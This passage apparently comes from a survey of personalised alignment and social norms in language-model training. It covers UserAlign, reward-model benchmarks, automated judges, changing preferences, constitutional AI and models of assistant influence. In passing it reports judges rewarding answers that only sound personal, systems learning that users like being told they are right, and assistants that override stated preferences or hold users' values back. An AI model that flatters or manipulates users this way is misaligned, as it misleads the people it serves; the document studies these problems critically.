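The system can also ask the user about her preferences instead of relying on past data. In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) have a model write 20 different answers to a request. Their method, UserAlign, then shows the user two answers at a time and uses her choices to find the best of the 20. Each comparison pairs the current favourite with the answer that could still beat it by the largest margin.

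UserAlign learns quickly because it assumes that every choice is free of error. With two features, Ana's weights could at first point in any direction, a range of 360 degrees. When she picks an answer with d = (1, −1), the method discards every direction that would have favoured the other answer, which leaves 180 degrees. Her choices with d = (1, 0) and d = (0, −1) narrow the range to 135 and then 90 degrees. Her true direction is in the middle of that final range.

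Under the same assumption, one mistaken choice can rule out the user's true direction. If Ana had picked the chattier answer in the third comparison, only a 45-degree range of directions would remain, and it would not include her true one. The penalised fit earlier in this section only became less confident after the same mistake. Pădurean and colleagues argue that people have clear and stable preferences during a short session about one task. If the choices contradict each other so much that no direction is left, UserAlign uses the best-fitting estimate.

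The team recruited 960 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Among those who followed their own tastes on food questions, UserAlign's final answer beat the model's default answer 79% of the time after five comparisons and 86% after ten. When the system chose the comparisons at random, its final answer won 77% of the time after ten. An answer drawn at random from the pool won 44% of the time. People may have seen the winning answer several times before the final test, which could have made them more likely to keep choosing it.

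Ten comparisons are reasonable for planning a dinner party but too many for asking how long to boil an egg. UserAlign treats every request separately, so Ana would have to make new comparisons for her next question.

### What each method asks for and keeps

| Method | Needed from a new user | Work for each new user | Kept about the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward factorisation | About 10 comparisons | Fit a few weights | A short list of weights |
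| Variational preference learning | A few comparisons | Run an encoder once | A hidden vector |
| Meta Reward Modeling | A few comparisons | One training step, or a few | A short list of weights |
| P-GenRM | A few past choices | Write up to 24 evaluations of each answer | Past choices and a written persona |
| DPO with an adapter | Tens of thousands of pairs in tests | 4.27 hours of training | An adapter |
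| Latent-variable DPO | Tens of thousands of pairs in tests | 0.63 hours of training | A small network |
| Personalized Soups | A share for each trait | Merge existing models | The shares |
| FSPO | 4 to 8 comparisons | None, but every prompt is long | The comparisons themselves |
| POPI | 4 to 8 comparisons | Write one summary | A readable summary |
| UserAlign | 5 to 10 comparisons per request | Choose questions and refit after each answer | Nothing, once the request is over |

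None of these methods can infer a user's preferences before she has provided any information. With no choices to fit, the penalised estimate of Ana's weights is (0, 0), which predicts a 50/50 split, as the pooled reward model did. Meta Reward Modeling and variational preference learning start from a typical user, which helps most people but predicts poorly for those with unusual tastes. Starting instead from a profile based on age or occupation means relying on a stereotype.

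The methods also differ in how easily a user can check what the system has inferred about her. Ana can read a POPI summary and correct any mistakes. She can do little with a hidden vector, or even with the weights in reward factorisation, which apply to unnamed features. But anyone else who obtains a readable profile can read it too. Cai and colleagues warn that a model may reveal sensitive information about people even when the developer has removed their names from the data. Keeping the data on the user's own device reduces this risk but makes it harder to learn from other people's data, which most of these methods rely on.

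Most of the methods assume that a person's preferences stay the same, so a profile from last year may describe a user as a beginner when she is now an expert. A system that fits its user closely will also learn that she enjoys being told she is right, and the losses above treat that preference the same way as a preference for detail.

The clearest examples of personalisation in deployed assistants are written profiles and remembered facts. ChatGPT, for instance, lets users write standing instructions and can carry information from one conversation to the next. Guan and colleagues still described it in March 2025 as taking a one-size-fits-all approach, which was fair to its training but not to these features. These features do not show whether a company also fits reward weights, embeddings or adapters to individual users. Some research on such methods comes from large companies, including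 P-GenRM from Alibaba and POPI from a team mostly at Amazon, but the published benchmark results are not evidence that either company uses its method in a product.

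## Does personalisation give people answers they prefer?

People prefer tailored answers when they have just shown a system what they want. In the UserAlign experiment, after five comparisons on food questions, the tailored answer beat the default 79% of the time. An assistant usually has to work from older and vaguer evidence, such as last month's conversations. Researchers have mostly tested that harder case with simulated users or with language models as judges, which are imperfect substitutes for the person who asked.

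### Real and simulated users

PRISM, the dataset behind several results in the previous section, records the preferences of real people. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes 1,500 participants from 75 countries, who held 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers. The British and American samples match the census. The dataset links each rating to a detailed profile of the participant, so researchers can fit a method to some of a person's ratings and check whether it predicts the rest.

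The PRISM team concentrated on controversial and value-laden subjects, where they expected people to disagree, so the dataset may make personalisation look more useful than it would be for everyday requests. Even so, the gains on PRISM have been modest. P-GenRM beat a reward model that ignored the user by only about five percentage points, although many participants rated inconsistently, which limits what any method can achieve.

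PersonalLLM, another public dataset, simulates users by mixing the scores of existing reward models in different proportions. Suppose one reward model gives answer A 3 points and answer B 1 point, and another gives A 0 points and B 4. A simulated user who gives the first model 80% of the weight scores A at 2.4 and B at 1.6, so she prefers A. A user who weights the models equally scores A at 1.5 and B at 2.5, so she prefers B.

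Simulated users can make as many comparisons as a researcher needs, and their true preferences are known. This makes them useful for testing how many choices a method needs, or whether it fails when tastes conflict. But their preferences can only reflect qualities that the reward models already measure. Simulations also favour methods that share their assumptions. Reward factorisation assumes that a user's score is a weighted sum, which is how PersonalLLM constructs its users, so success on PersonalLLM is weak evidence that the method works for people whose preferences don't fit that form.

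### What knowing the user is worth

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, based their simulated users on real choices. They used 128,317 comparisons from Arena, a website where visitors write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote. To these they fitted an extended Bradley-Terry model, in which user u gives an answer the score

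w_u · φ − a_u · L(s) + δ_m

Here φ lists the answer's style features, such as length, tables and links, along with a few facts about the model that wrote it. The number s is the answer's factual accuracy, which a language model scores from 0 to 10, and L(s) is the number of points an answer loses for being inaccurate. The last term is the general appeal of model m. The weights w_u and a_u depend on both the user and the prompt.

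Accuracy matters most. For the average user, an answer with an accuracy of 7 loses 0.29 points and one with an accuracy of 3 loses 1.3, so she picks the more accurate answer 73% of the time if the two are otherwise alike. Users are more evenly split on style. A table makes an answer slightly more attractive to the average user, but 42% of users would rather not have one, and 46% dislike emoji.

The team then drew 1,000 simulated users from the fitted range of tastes and collected answers to 4,916 prompts from ten language models. A program called a router chose which of the ten answers to serve. The team compared it with always serving the answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the ten models for the average user.

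The resulting win rates are predictions, because nobody voted on the router's choices. For each user and prompt, the fitted model converts the difference in scores into a probability, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. A router given only the prompt had a predicted win rate of 54%, and one also given the user's tastes reached 65%. The second router chose something other than Gemini's answer 71% of the time, and its predicted win rate in those cases was also 71%. Cases where it chose Gemini's answer count as ties.

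| What the system knows | What it does | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Picks one of ten models' answers | 54% |
| The prompt and the user's tastes | Picks one of ten models' answers | 65% |
| The prompt and the user's tastes | Picks one of ten answers by Gemini | 61% |
| The prompt and 40 past choices | Picks one of ten models' answers | 60% |
| The prompt and 40 past choices | Picks a model before it answers | 54% |
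| The user's tastes | Gives Gemini written instructions | 68% |

Much of the router's advantage comes from having ten drafts to choose from. When all ten drafts came from Gemini, the router kept about two thirds of its average gain in score. But writing ten answers and discarding nine takes a lot of computation, and the advantage mostly disappears if the system has to pick a model before any answers are written. Two answers by the same model to the same prompt can differ a lot, so it is hard to predict which model will do best.

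Written instructions avoid this drawback. For each of 100 simulated users, Fradkin and colleagues turned the user's strongest tastes into at most four plain instructions, such as a request for concise answers or for tables, and added them to Gemini's prompt. On the same 100 prompts, Gemini with these instructions won 68% of the time and the personalised router won 65%. The instructions helped only the user they described; for the average user, the instructed answers won 49% of the time.

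The comparison favours the instructions because the same fitted tastes were used to produce them and to score the answers. Links alone accounted for 42% of the improvement, and the scoring gives credit for a link whether or not it works. If links earned no credit, the instructions would win 61% of the time and the router 64%.

A more serious uncertainty is whether individual people have consistent tastes. Arena links few votes to the same voter, and the team did not use those links, so someone who wants an answer in a table one day and in plain prose the next would look like two people with opposite tastes. All the figures in the table assume that tastes persist from one prompt to the next. If they don't, the 60% figure overstates the benefit of learning from past choices.

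The study did not test any method that retrains a model for each user, but it suggests that such methods would find it hard to beat a few lines of text. Most papers compare a personalised model with one that knows nothing about the user, but a developer choosing between an adapter and a few lines of text needs a comparison of the two. In the tests of POPI in the previous section, written summaries also did better than learned embeddings, by a wide margin for complex personas. Retraining might still work better for tastes that people cannot easily put into words, which a test based on tables, links and length would miss.

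### Scoring answers for a particular person

A reward model for personalised answers should recognise which of two good answers suits a given user. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. Each question came from a different user and had a list of points that the user wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to cover those points and another to avoid them.

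The chosen and rejected answers were meant to be equally good in general and to differ only in how well they met the user's wishes. Human raters scored both on a scale from 1 to 5. The chosen answers averaged 4.8 to 4.9 for covering the user's points, and the rejected ones averaged less than 1.5. General quality was close but not equal. In the questions about society, for instance, helpfulness averaged 4.97 for the chosen answers and 4.30 for the rejected ones.

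The best reward model, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right answer 75.94% of the time in its best subject and 72.36% in its worst, where guessing would give 50%. Ma and colleagues did not show the models anything about the user in this main test. The score therefore reflects how often a person's wishes match what most people would want, plus any general differences that remain between the answers, rather than how well a model uses personal information. Even a simple classifier that saw only the frequencies of words like "the" and "of" could tell chosen answers from rejected ones 61% to 65% of the time.

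When Gemini received the user's list of points, its accuracy rose to between 98% and 99%. So the answers are easy to tell apart given a list of what the user wants, and the hard part is inferring that from her history. Adding her past questions to the prompt made standard reward models less accurate. When a separate model first turned the history into a list of likely wishes, accuracy returned to its original level and often exceeded it.

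Ma and colleagues also argue that accuracy on their test predicts how useful a reward model will be in training, but their evidence is thin. They ranked six reward models by accuracy and by the quality of the resulting answers. The rank correlation was 0.37 when the models were used for PPO training and 0.26 when they were used to pick the best of 16 answers. With six models, correlations of that size can easily arise by chance. The least accurate model came second in both tests of answer quality.

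### What human raters think of personalised answers

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) studied the whole process of personalisation, from old conversations to a new answer, with people checking each stage. The data included 550 conversations by 50 real users, drawn from existing datasets.

Language models first extracted lasting facts about each user. The share of these facts that annotators found doubtful or wrong was 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for the artificial ones in earlier benchmarks. Models often drew conclusions from too little evidence, for example that a user was learning French because she had once asked for a translation. They also mistook details of a task for facts about the user. One model recorded that a user had five years of marketing experience, when the experience belonged to a fictional applicant in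 a cover letter.

The models also treated too many of the extracted facts as relevant. Given a new request and a list of facts, each human annotator judged about 20% of the facts relevant, while the models selected 40% to 60%. Before training, a small Qwen model marked a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question. GRPO training on the human judgments raised the share of its selections that people agreed with from 27% to 61%.

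In the last stage, five models wrote personalised answers using only facts that most annotators had judged relevant. Three annotators then compared these answers with generic ones and rated 54.6% of them equal to or worse than the generic versions. On average, personalisation slightly improved answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and made answers from two of the open-weight models worse.

This result is very different from UserAlign's 79%, but the two experiments measured different things. In UserAlign, people chose for themselves, about a request they were working on at the time. Zhang and colleagues asked strangers to imagine what another person would like. Strangers can recognise an awkward reference to someone's job, but they may not notice that an explanation is at the right level for that person. The study is therefore good evidence that current systems misread and overuse personal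 facts, but weaker evidence about how satisfied the users themselves would have been.

### Can a language model judge on the user's behalf?

Automated judges usually agree with human raters when told what the user wants. In Ma and colleagues' test, a judge given the user's list of points agreed with human raters on 97.5% of pairs. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) reports 90% agreement between a judge and the majority of human raters, based on 419 judgments by nine graduate students who read the same user profile as the judge.

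Agreement is much lower when the judge has to assess without help whether an answer uses personal information sensibly. In the last stage of Zhang and colleagues' study, every automated judge rated personalised answers higher than the human annotators did, and the best judge's ratings correlated with theirs at only about 0.37. This low correlation is less of a concern than the inflated scores, because the annotators' own ratings correlated with each other at 0.33, whereas inflated scores can make a useless method look successful.

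Part of the inflation comes from phrases that mention a fact about the user, such as "Given your interest in machine learning". Several open-weight judges scored answers higher for including such phrases, even though people were indifferent to them. Models that wrote these phrases more often also gave them a larger scoring boost as judges.

*APM* (2026) isolated this weakness by telling a Qwen model to act as if it knew the user well, without giving it any information about her. When the judge had no information about her either, this instruction raised the model's personalisation score by 369%, to 8.9 out of 10. When the judge had a randomly chosen profile to check the answers against, the same instruction raised the score by only 12.5%. A judge therefore needs specific preferences to check. If it is only asked to rate "how personalised" an answer is, it tends to reward answers that merely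 sound personal.

Automated judges also miss answers that should have used personal information and didn't. In 100 scenarios from *PersEvalBench* (2026), two human annotators each recognised 94.4% of such failures, while the strongest automated judge reported there recognised 63.9%. Automated judges sometimes called these answers too personal instead.

The hardest test is to predict what the actual user thinks. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), researchers interviewed about 20 people who had received reports on scientific literature tailored to their interests. Four language models tried to predict which parts had satisfied them, and none did significantly better than always giving the most common answer. The sample is small and the task specialised, but the opinions came from the users themselves. The GPT-4o win rates for POPI and its rivals are more trustworthy than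 a personalisation score alone, because the judge had a description of each simulated user, but they still measure how well answers fit that description rather than whether a real person likes them.

### Preferences that change

Personalisation becomes harder when a user's preferences change. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman who likes to explore questions through Socratic discussion. After becoming a chief executive, she prefers direct advice but never tells the assistant. Even an assistant that remembers her earlier request perfectly will give her the wrong kind of answer.

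The team wrote a program that first sets how a simulated user's preferences change and then generates six months of conversations to match. The user mentions the life event behind each change without stating her new preference. At the end, a model chooses among five replies, one of which often fits the old preference. The final test had 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users.

The best of the 25 models in the main test, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% correctly, and ten scored below the 20% expected from guessing. The scores are low partly because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without seeing the history, so common sense tends to point to the wrong reply. All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but only by 2.7 percentage points on average. When they made a mistake, they chose the outdated reply 29% of the time,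 compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly across the wrong replies.

A smaller experiment separates memory from inference more clearly. It kept only the relevant conversations for 200 questions. GPT-6 Astra then scored 27% and Gemini 4 Argon 58%, no better than with the full six-month history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points respectively, which suggests that the models often failed to infer the change from the evidence they had. When a three-person panel was shown the old preference and the user's remarks about the event, a majority chose the intended new preference in 87% of 60 cases.

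The usual way to give an assistant a long memory is to search the history for relevant passages, but this made the results worse. A search for how someone likes to receive advice doesn't find their remark about a new job, because the remark doesn't mention advice.

A December 2026 study of nine models and 27,720 test items reportedly found a far larger gap. According to Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026), a post on a machine-written blog, the models followed stated changes almost perfectly but got only 2.2% to 13.3% of the implied ones right, while people got 93.3%. Presenting the task as an ordinary conversation instead of a test improved accuracy by 52 points, but the models then began to override preferences users had stated outright. The exact figures may be wrong because they come from an automated summary, but their direction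 agrees with *HorizonBench*.

Overriding is a danger because most events don't greatly change people's tastes. To make their simulation realistic, Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Before a planned experience, participants rated six preferences it might affect, and they rated them again two weeks later. Only 17.5% of the 470 events with complete ratings were followed by a large change, defined as a shift of at least three points on a seven-point scale in two to five of the six preferences. Some of those shifts may have been ordinary inconsistency in people's ratings.

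Records of what people do online also show more stability than change. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) analyses 1,554 long-running interests, based on a million real actions by users. People kept returning to 77% of these interests, and 13% faded. Clicking on a subject differs from preferring a style of answer, but an assistant that discarded its profile of a user after every piece of news about them would probably be wrong more often than one that kept it. If a user became a chief executive, the assistant could ask whether she still wanted to debate every question. In *HorizonBench*, a single sentence from the user helped more than any method of searching the user's past.

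## How do social norms get into a model?

A diner in New York may dislike tipping and wish restaurants paid their waiters more. She will probably tip anyway, and she may think less of a friend who leaves nothing. Tipping is a social norm, and norms depend on what people expect of one another, not on how much they like them. A poll of people's wishes can therefore give the wrong answer about how someone should behave.

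In a hypothetical example, a visitor asks an assistant whether to tip after dinner. Answer A recommends leaving 20%, and answer B nothing. Of 100 raters, 70 would like tipping to disappear, but 90 think that a customer has to tip as long as waiters depend on tips. If the developer asks which custom the raters would rather live with, B wins 70% of the comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry model scores it 0.85 points higher. If the developer instead asks the same raters which answer tells the visitor how to behave, A wins 90% and scores 2.20 points higher.

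A model's behaviour can also be popular but impermissible when it benefits some people at the expense of others. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) imagine a developer asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most say yes. Their answers accurately measure their enjoyment, but don't establish whether the model may copy the stories. Tan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto. A weighted average of preferences can't represent a veto, because even if an author's objection counts 1,000 times as much as a reader's wish, 1,001 readers can outvote her.

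A norm of this kind limits which answers are acceptable. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, give the example of an assistant that may draft a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer testimonial. If the honest pitch is worth 7 points to the user, the pitch with the fake testimonial 9, and a refusal 0, subtracting one point for dishonesty still leaves the fake testimonial ahead by 8 to 7. A rule that excludes dishonest answers makes the honest pitch the best remaining option.

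Preference training uses scores rather than explicit rules, so how reliably a model follows a norm depends on the share of raters who enforce it. If 99% of raters prefer a pitch without a fake testimonial to a pitch with one, the pitch with the testimonial scores 4.6 points lower. With β = 0.5 and a reference policy that writes both pitches equally often, the trained policy includes a fake testimonial in about one in 10,000 answers. If only 60% of raters prefer the pitch without it, the trained policy still includes one in 31% of answers.

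### Instructions, raters and prompts

The simplest way to put a norm into a model is to write it into the raters' instructions. OpenAI asked InstructGPT's raters to judge helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. It told them to put helpfulness first while collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Such choices have large effects. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' jailbreak test, a reward model trained on harmlessness labels scored the safe answer higher, but one trained on helpfulness labels did not.

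The choice of raters matters too, because people differ in which violations they notice. Tan and colleagues warn that if most raters are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a model trained on their labels will almost certainly cause harm. Suppose 10% of the raters belong to a minority, and they all find a joke about that minority demeaning, but nobody else does. Then 90% of the raters will label the joke harmless. If the developer instead recruits half the raters from the minority, the labels will split evenly. Tan and colleagues argue that giving more weight to the people most affected can be fairer, and that these people are often better informed about the harm. OpenAI used a related criterion for InstructGPT, selecting contractors partly for their ability to spot potentially harmful answers.

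Norms also enter through the choice of prompts, since raters can enforce a norm only in situations the prompts cover. If no prompt in the data mentions restaurants, the model's advice on tipping comes from its earlier training and from what it generalises from other topics. Tan and colleagues expect such generalisation to be poor, because a reward model learns how good an answer is for one kind of task rather than overall.

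### Written principles

In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model takes over the raters' job of judging harm. It applies a list of written principles, called a constitution. The method has six steps:

1. The developer gives a helpful model requests that tend to provoke harmful answers, such as a request for a letter that will scare the drummer into moving out. The model writes a threatening letter.
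2. The developer asks the model to criticise its own letter in the light of one of the principles.
3. The model rewrites the letter to address the criticism. The second and third steps can repeat with other principles.
4. The developer fine-tunes a model on the rewritten answers.
5. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each of many requests. A feedback model reads both, along with a principle, and judges which answer fits the principle better.
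6. The developer trains a reward model on these judgments, together with human choices about helpfulness, and then trains the policy with reinforcement learning.

The fifth step uses preference pairs again. The feedback model judges each pair with a probability, which records how uncertain the judgment is. If it gives the polite letter an 80% chance of fitting the principle better, the reward model's loss is lowest when the polite letter scores log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 points higher than the other letter. A developer could use the same pairs for DPO.

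Conflicting principles can therefore cause the same problems as disagreeing raters. Anthropic drew the principle for each comparison at random. If a principle about honesty favours one answer and a principle about kindness favours the other, the training labels conflict, and the reward model learns a compromise that nobody wrote down.

Anyone can read written principles and argue about them, which is much harder with 100,000 labels. But principles still need interpreting. A rule against threats does not settle whether mentioning the landlord is a threat. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares this with the work of a judge, who starts from general rules and looks at earlier cases to see how they apply. Anthropic's 2023 constitution drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose rules are very general. Some researchers are therefore experimenting with case-based alignment,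 in which the model also receives decided examples. A few letters that mention the landlord, each marked acceptable or unacceptable, would give the feedback model more guidance than another abstract principle.

### Are preferences the right target?

Tan and colleagues argue that the common description of RLHF and DPO as aligning a model with human preferences is inaccurate, and that preferences would be the wrong goal anyway.

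Their argument starts from what developers ask raters, which is usually whether an answer follows the instructions, or whether it is harmful or true. A rater can judge that an answer is a good reply to a stranger's request without wanting it herself. This is a fair description of InstructGPT, whose contractors mostly judged replies to other people's prompts. It fits PRISM and Arena less well, because people there rated answers to their own prompts.

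If raters are judging answers against a standard, their choices are evidence about that standard, and the model should be trained to meet it rather than to match their choices. This matters when raters disagree. A 60/40 split over a matter of taste means there are two groups to please, but the same split over whether a letter is threatening may mean that 40% of the raters misread it or that the instructions were vague.

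A person's own wishes cannot serve as the standard for an assistant. What she wants changes over time and depends on her situation, the people around her and what she believes she can get, so someone with few opportunities may learn to want little. An assistant that serves her for years has to decide which of her changing preferences to act on, and it cannot decide that from the preferences alone.

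Tan and colleagues conclude that the right standard depends on the system's role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general assistant should act as a good assistant would, by admitting when it is unsure what the user wants, helping the user think through a hard choice without pretending to know the answer, putting the user's lasting values ahead of a passing impulse, and avoiding harm to others. The assistant still learns what each user likes, but the standard governs how it uses that knowledge.

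Finally, Tan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate the standards, and argue that people can agree on rules more easily than on how much each person's benefit should count. Where no real agreement exists, they would accept rules that people would hypothetically agree to. This is the weakest part of the argument, because somebody, usually the developer, has to guess what those rules are.

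### The case for preferences

Stuart Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that we cannot necessarily articulate our values and needs. He therefore proposes that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, that it should start out uncertain about what they are, and that it should learn about them mainly from human behaviour. A written standard leaves out whatever its writers forgot, but a machine that is uncertain about people's preferences has a reason to keep learning about them.

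There is also a mathematical argument, which Tan and colleagues set out before rejecting it. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about decisions on behalf of a group. Suppose that every person's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, so that a utility function U_i can represent them, and that the AI system's preferences satisfy the axioms too. Suppose also that everyone has the same beliefs about the facts, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Then the system's own utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

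U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + w_nU_n(x)

On this view, a norm that cannot be expressed as a weighted sum breaks one of these assumptions, and its defenders should explain which.

Someone who favours relying on preferences can also accept the verdict on the copyrighted stories. The developer asked readers only what they would enjoy, but readers also care about how authors are treated. Tan and colleagues mention that everyone might prefer a copyright veto once they properly understood its costs and benefits. If so, the veto follows from people's preferences, and the developer's mistake was to ask too narrow a question. The same reasoning applies to the diners who dislike tipping but don't want waiters to earn too little.

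Tan and colleagues answer that Harsanyi's assumptions are too strong, because people often find two options impossible to rank and his weights require comparing one person's benefit with another's. They also doubt that a richer model of preferences is enough. Utility functions can account for social norms or other people's welfare, but they don't distinguish an oppressive norm that someone has absorbed from one she would defend on reflection.

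This last point seems right, but it also applies to negotiated standards, since people bring the norms they have absorbed to the negotiation. The two sides are also closer in practice than in theory. Neither treats a rater's choice between two answers as the goal, and both would object to a developer deciding what is allowed by asking people what they enjoy. They disagree only where well-informed people would still want something that an agreed standard forbids.

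### Letting the public write the rules

With Constitutional AI, developers can ask the public for principles instead of labels. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, tried this in 2023. They recruited about 1,000 Americans, who used the online platform Polis to propose rules for an AI system and vote on one another's proposals. The participants contributed more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes.

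Polis sorts voters into groups with similar opinions, and the organisers favoured statements that every group supported. They scored each statement by multiplying the groups' levels of agreement. If 98% of one group and 30% of another support a statement, it scores 0.98 × 0.30 = 0.29. A statement with 65% and 60% support scores 0.39 and ranks higher, even though its average support is slightly lower. This method protects minorities better than a simple majority vote, but it left out the questions that most divide the public, such as whether an AI should put the common good before individual liberty.

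About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics and expressed similar political views, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test. The effect of the new constitution was measurable but modest, given that about half of its ideas were new.

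In 2025, OpenAI instead asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to rank possible answers to contentious prompts, and compared their rankings with its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI adopted some of the changes their answers suggested and postponed or rejected others. The exercise directly changed the document, so it does not show how much any model's behaviour changed.

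In both projects the company made the final decisions. Anthropic screened the public's statements and reworded them as principles, and OpenAI decided which disagreements justified a change. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that developers report what a system's limits are, who set them and whether they suppress some groups' views more than others'. It also notes that consensus, majority rule and protection of the worst-off reflect different moral priorities, so a developer cannot choose among them on technical grounds alone.

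### Norms that differ from place to place

In New York a customer is expected to tip about 20%, and in Tokyo most restaurants expect no tip. A model that averaged the two norms would recommend 10%, which would look mean in New York and cause confusion in Tokyo. A compromise between norms can therefore be wrong everywhere, whereas a compromise between tastes at least gives everyone part of what they want.

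In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) use a mathematical model of two communities, placed at +1 and −1 on a scale of values. Each position is the one that works best locally. When people learn mainly from their own surroundings, each community stays at its best position. As the pressure to conform to everyone else grows, both drift towards 0, which suits neither. Tomašev and colleagues also find that one central set of values, chosen by a developer, pulls the communities together even when people hardly influence one another. A single constitution for all users would be such a set.

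Kazeev and Phan describe three ways researchers have proposed for a model to handle differences in values. The model can present the range of reasonable views, give each view as often as people hold it, or adopt a particular community's perspective when asked. For tipping, the third is best, because a visitor needs to know the custom of the city she is in. Giving each view as often as people hold it would be the worst, because the model would tell some visitors to New York not to tip.

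Models should not adapt to every local custom. In some places people consider small bribes a normal way to get things done, and Kazeev and Phan note that training a model on local preferences would push it towards helping with them. They also reject negotiated standards, arguing that people with harmful values would write those values into the agreement. They instead propose a fixed minimum for all models. A model should be as competent as possible while staying accurate, honest and lawful, and should adapt to local values only if it still meets that minimum.

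The proposal deals well with bribery, but someone still has to decide whose standards count. Kazeev and Phan admit that users would soon abandon an assistant that lectured them about every sales pitch, so they settle for a standard of honesty somewhat higher than that of the surrounding society, and someone has to judge how much higher.

Julia Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, quotes a warning by Khan and colleagues that narrow experiments and selective evidence can give an incomplete picture of how well existing models fit different cultures. A model may answer a questionnaire about values as a typical Japanese respondent would and still give a visitor to Tokyo bad advice.

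### Norms that change

A file of preference pairs reflects the norms of the time when people labelled it. Developers can collect new labels and train again, but Tomašev and colleagues show that even an assistant that keeps learning from its user can hold her back. Their model has three quantities: the user's values V, the assistant's picture of them M, and the values E that currently work best in her society. The first two change as follows:

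dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

The user moves towards the assistant's picture of her at a rate α, because the assistant influences her, and towards society's current norms at a rate w. The assistant updates its picture at a rate λ. Since that picture is based on her past, it always pulls her backwards. If norms move at a constant speed v, she ends up behind them by

v · (α + λ) / (λw)

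The table uses the default values from their simulations, w = 0.05 and v = 0.002.

| Assistant's influence α | Assistant's learning rate λ | How far the user trails behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.048 |

With the default settings, the assistant doubles the user's lag. She has little reason to notice, because the assistant's picture of her values is off by only 0.02. In the model, people use an assistant less as this gap grows, but at 0.02 the chance of using it is still 99.8%. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, in which user and assistant agree with each other while both fall behind.

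Faster learning helps, as the last row shows, though the authors warn that rapid updates could make the assistant's behaviour swing back and forth. Their main remedy is to weaken the assistant's influence whenever the user is far from current norms. If D is her distance from them, the influence changes at the rate

dα/dt = −c·α·D² + κ(α₀ − α)

where α₀ is its normal level, and c and κ set how fast it falls and recovers. With α₀ = 0.8, c = 1 and κ = 0.1, the influence settles at 0.07 if D stays at 1 and at 0.73 if D stays at 0.1. In a simulation of a sudden change in norms, this released a user whom a constant influence of 0.8 had trapped. It worked properly only when the assistant also learned faster during the change. Otherwise its picture stayed out of date and pulled her back once its influence recovered.

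The remedy depends on D, which can't be calculated without knowing the current norms. The simulation supplies these norms, but a real developer would have to estimate them, perhaps from last year's survey. If norms have shifted since then, a user who still holds last year's values will have a measured distance of zero. The assistant will keep its full influence and her values won't change, so the remedy will fail the person it was meant to help. A developer who did have up-to-date norms could train the model on them instead.

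The model also treats E as the right place to be. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no ethical claim, and that resisting a change in society is sometimes a moral duty. But their equations represent someone who resists a bad new norm in the same way as someone who has failed to keep up. The results come from theorems and simulated populations, typically of 1,000 users and their assistants, so they identify a risk without showing how large it is for real people.

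### How many values can DPO learn?

Even if everyone agreed on the norms and they never changed, a model would still have to learn a great many of them from limited examples. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (Im and Li, 2024) studies how the number of examples DPO needs grows with the number of values.

Im and Li use statements that express a value or its opposite. For risk aversion, one statement might favour safe investments and another large gambles. The model is asked whether it would make each statement. Im and Li represent each statement as a point in space and assume that each value has its own direction, at right angles to all the others. An example about risk therefore teaches the model almost nothing about other values, such as open-mindedness. With K values in the data, only one example in K concerns any given value, so the DPO margin for that value grows about K times more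 slowly than it would with a single value.

Let Q be the number of training examples on each side of each value. After a suitable amount of training, the share of new statements that the model gets wrong is at most

2KQ² · e^(−Q/45)

The exponential term shrinks so fast that a few more examples per value offset a large increase in the number of values. Solving for an error of 5% gives the following figures.

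| Number of values K | Examples per side of each value Q | Total examples 2KQ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 765 | 1,530 |
| 10 | 880 | 17,600 |
| 100 | 995 | 199,000 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of values adds only about 115 examples per side, so the requirement per side grows with the logarithm of the number of values. The total number of examples still grows slightly faster than the number of values. Im and Li's own figure for 10 values is more than 875 examples per value.

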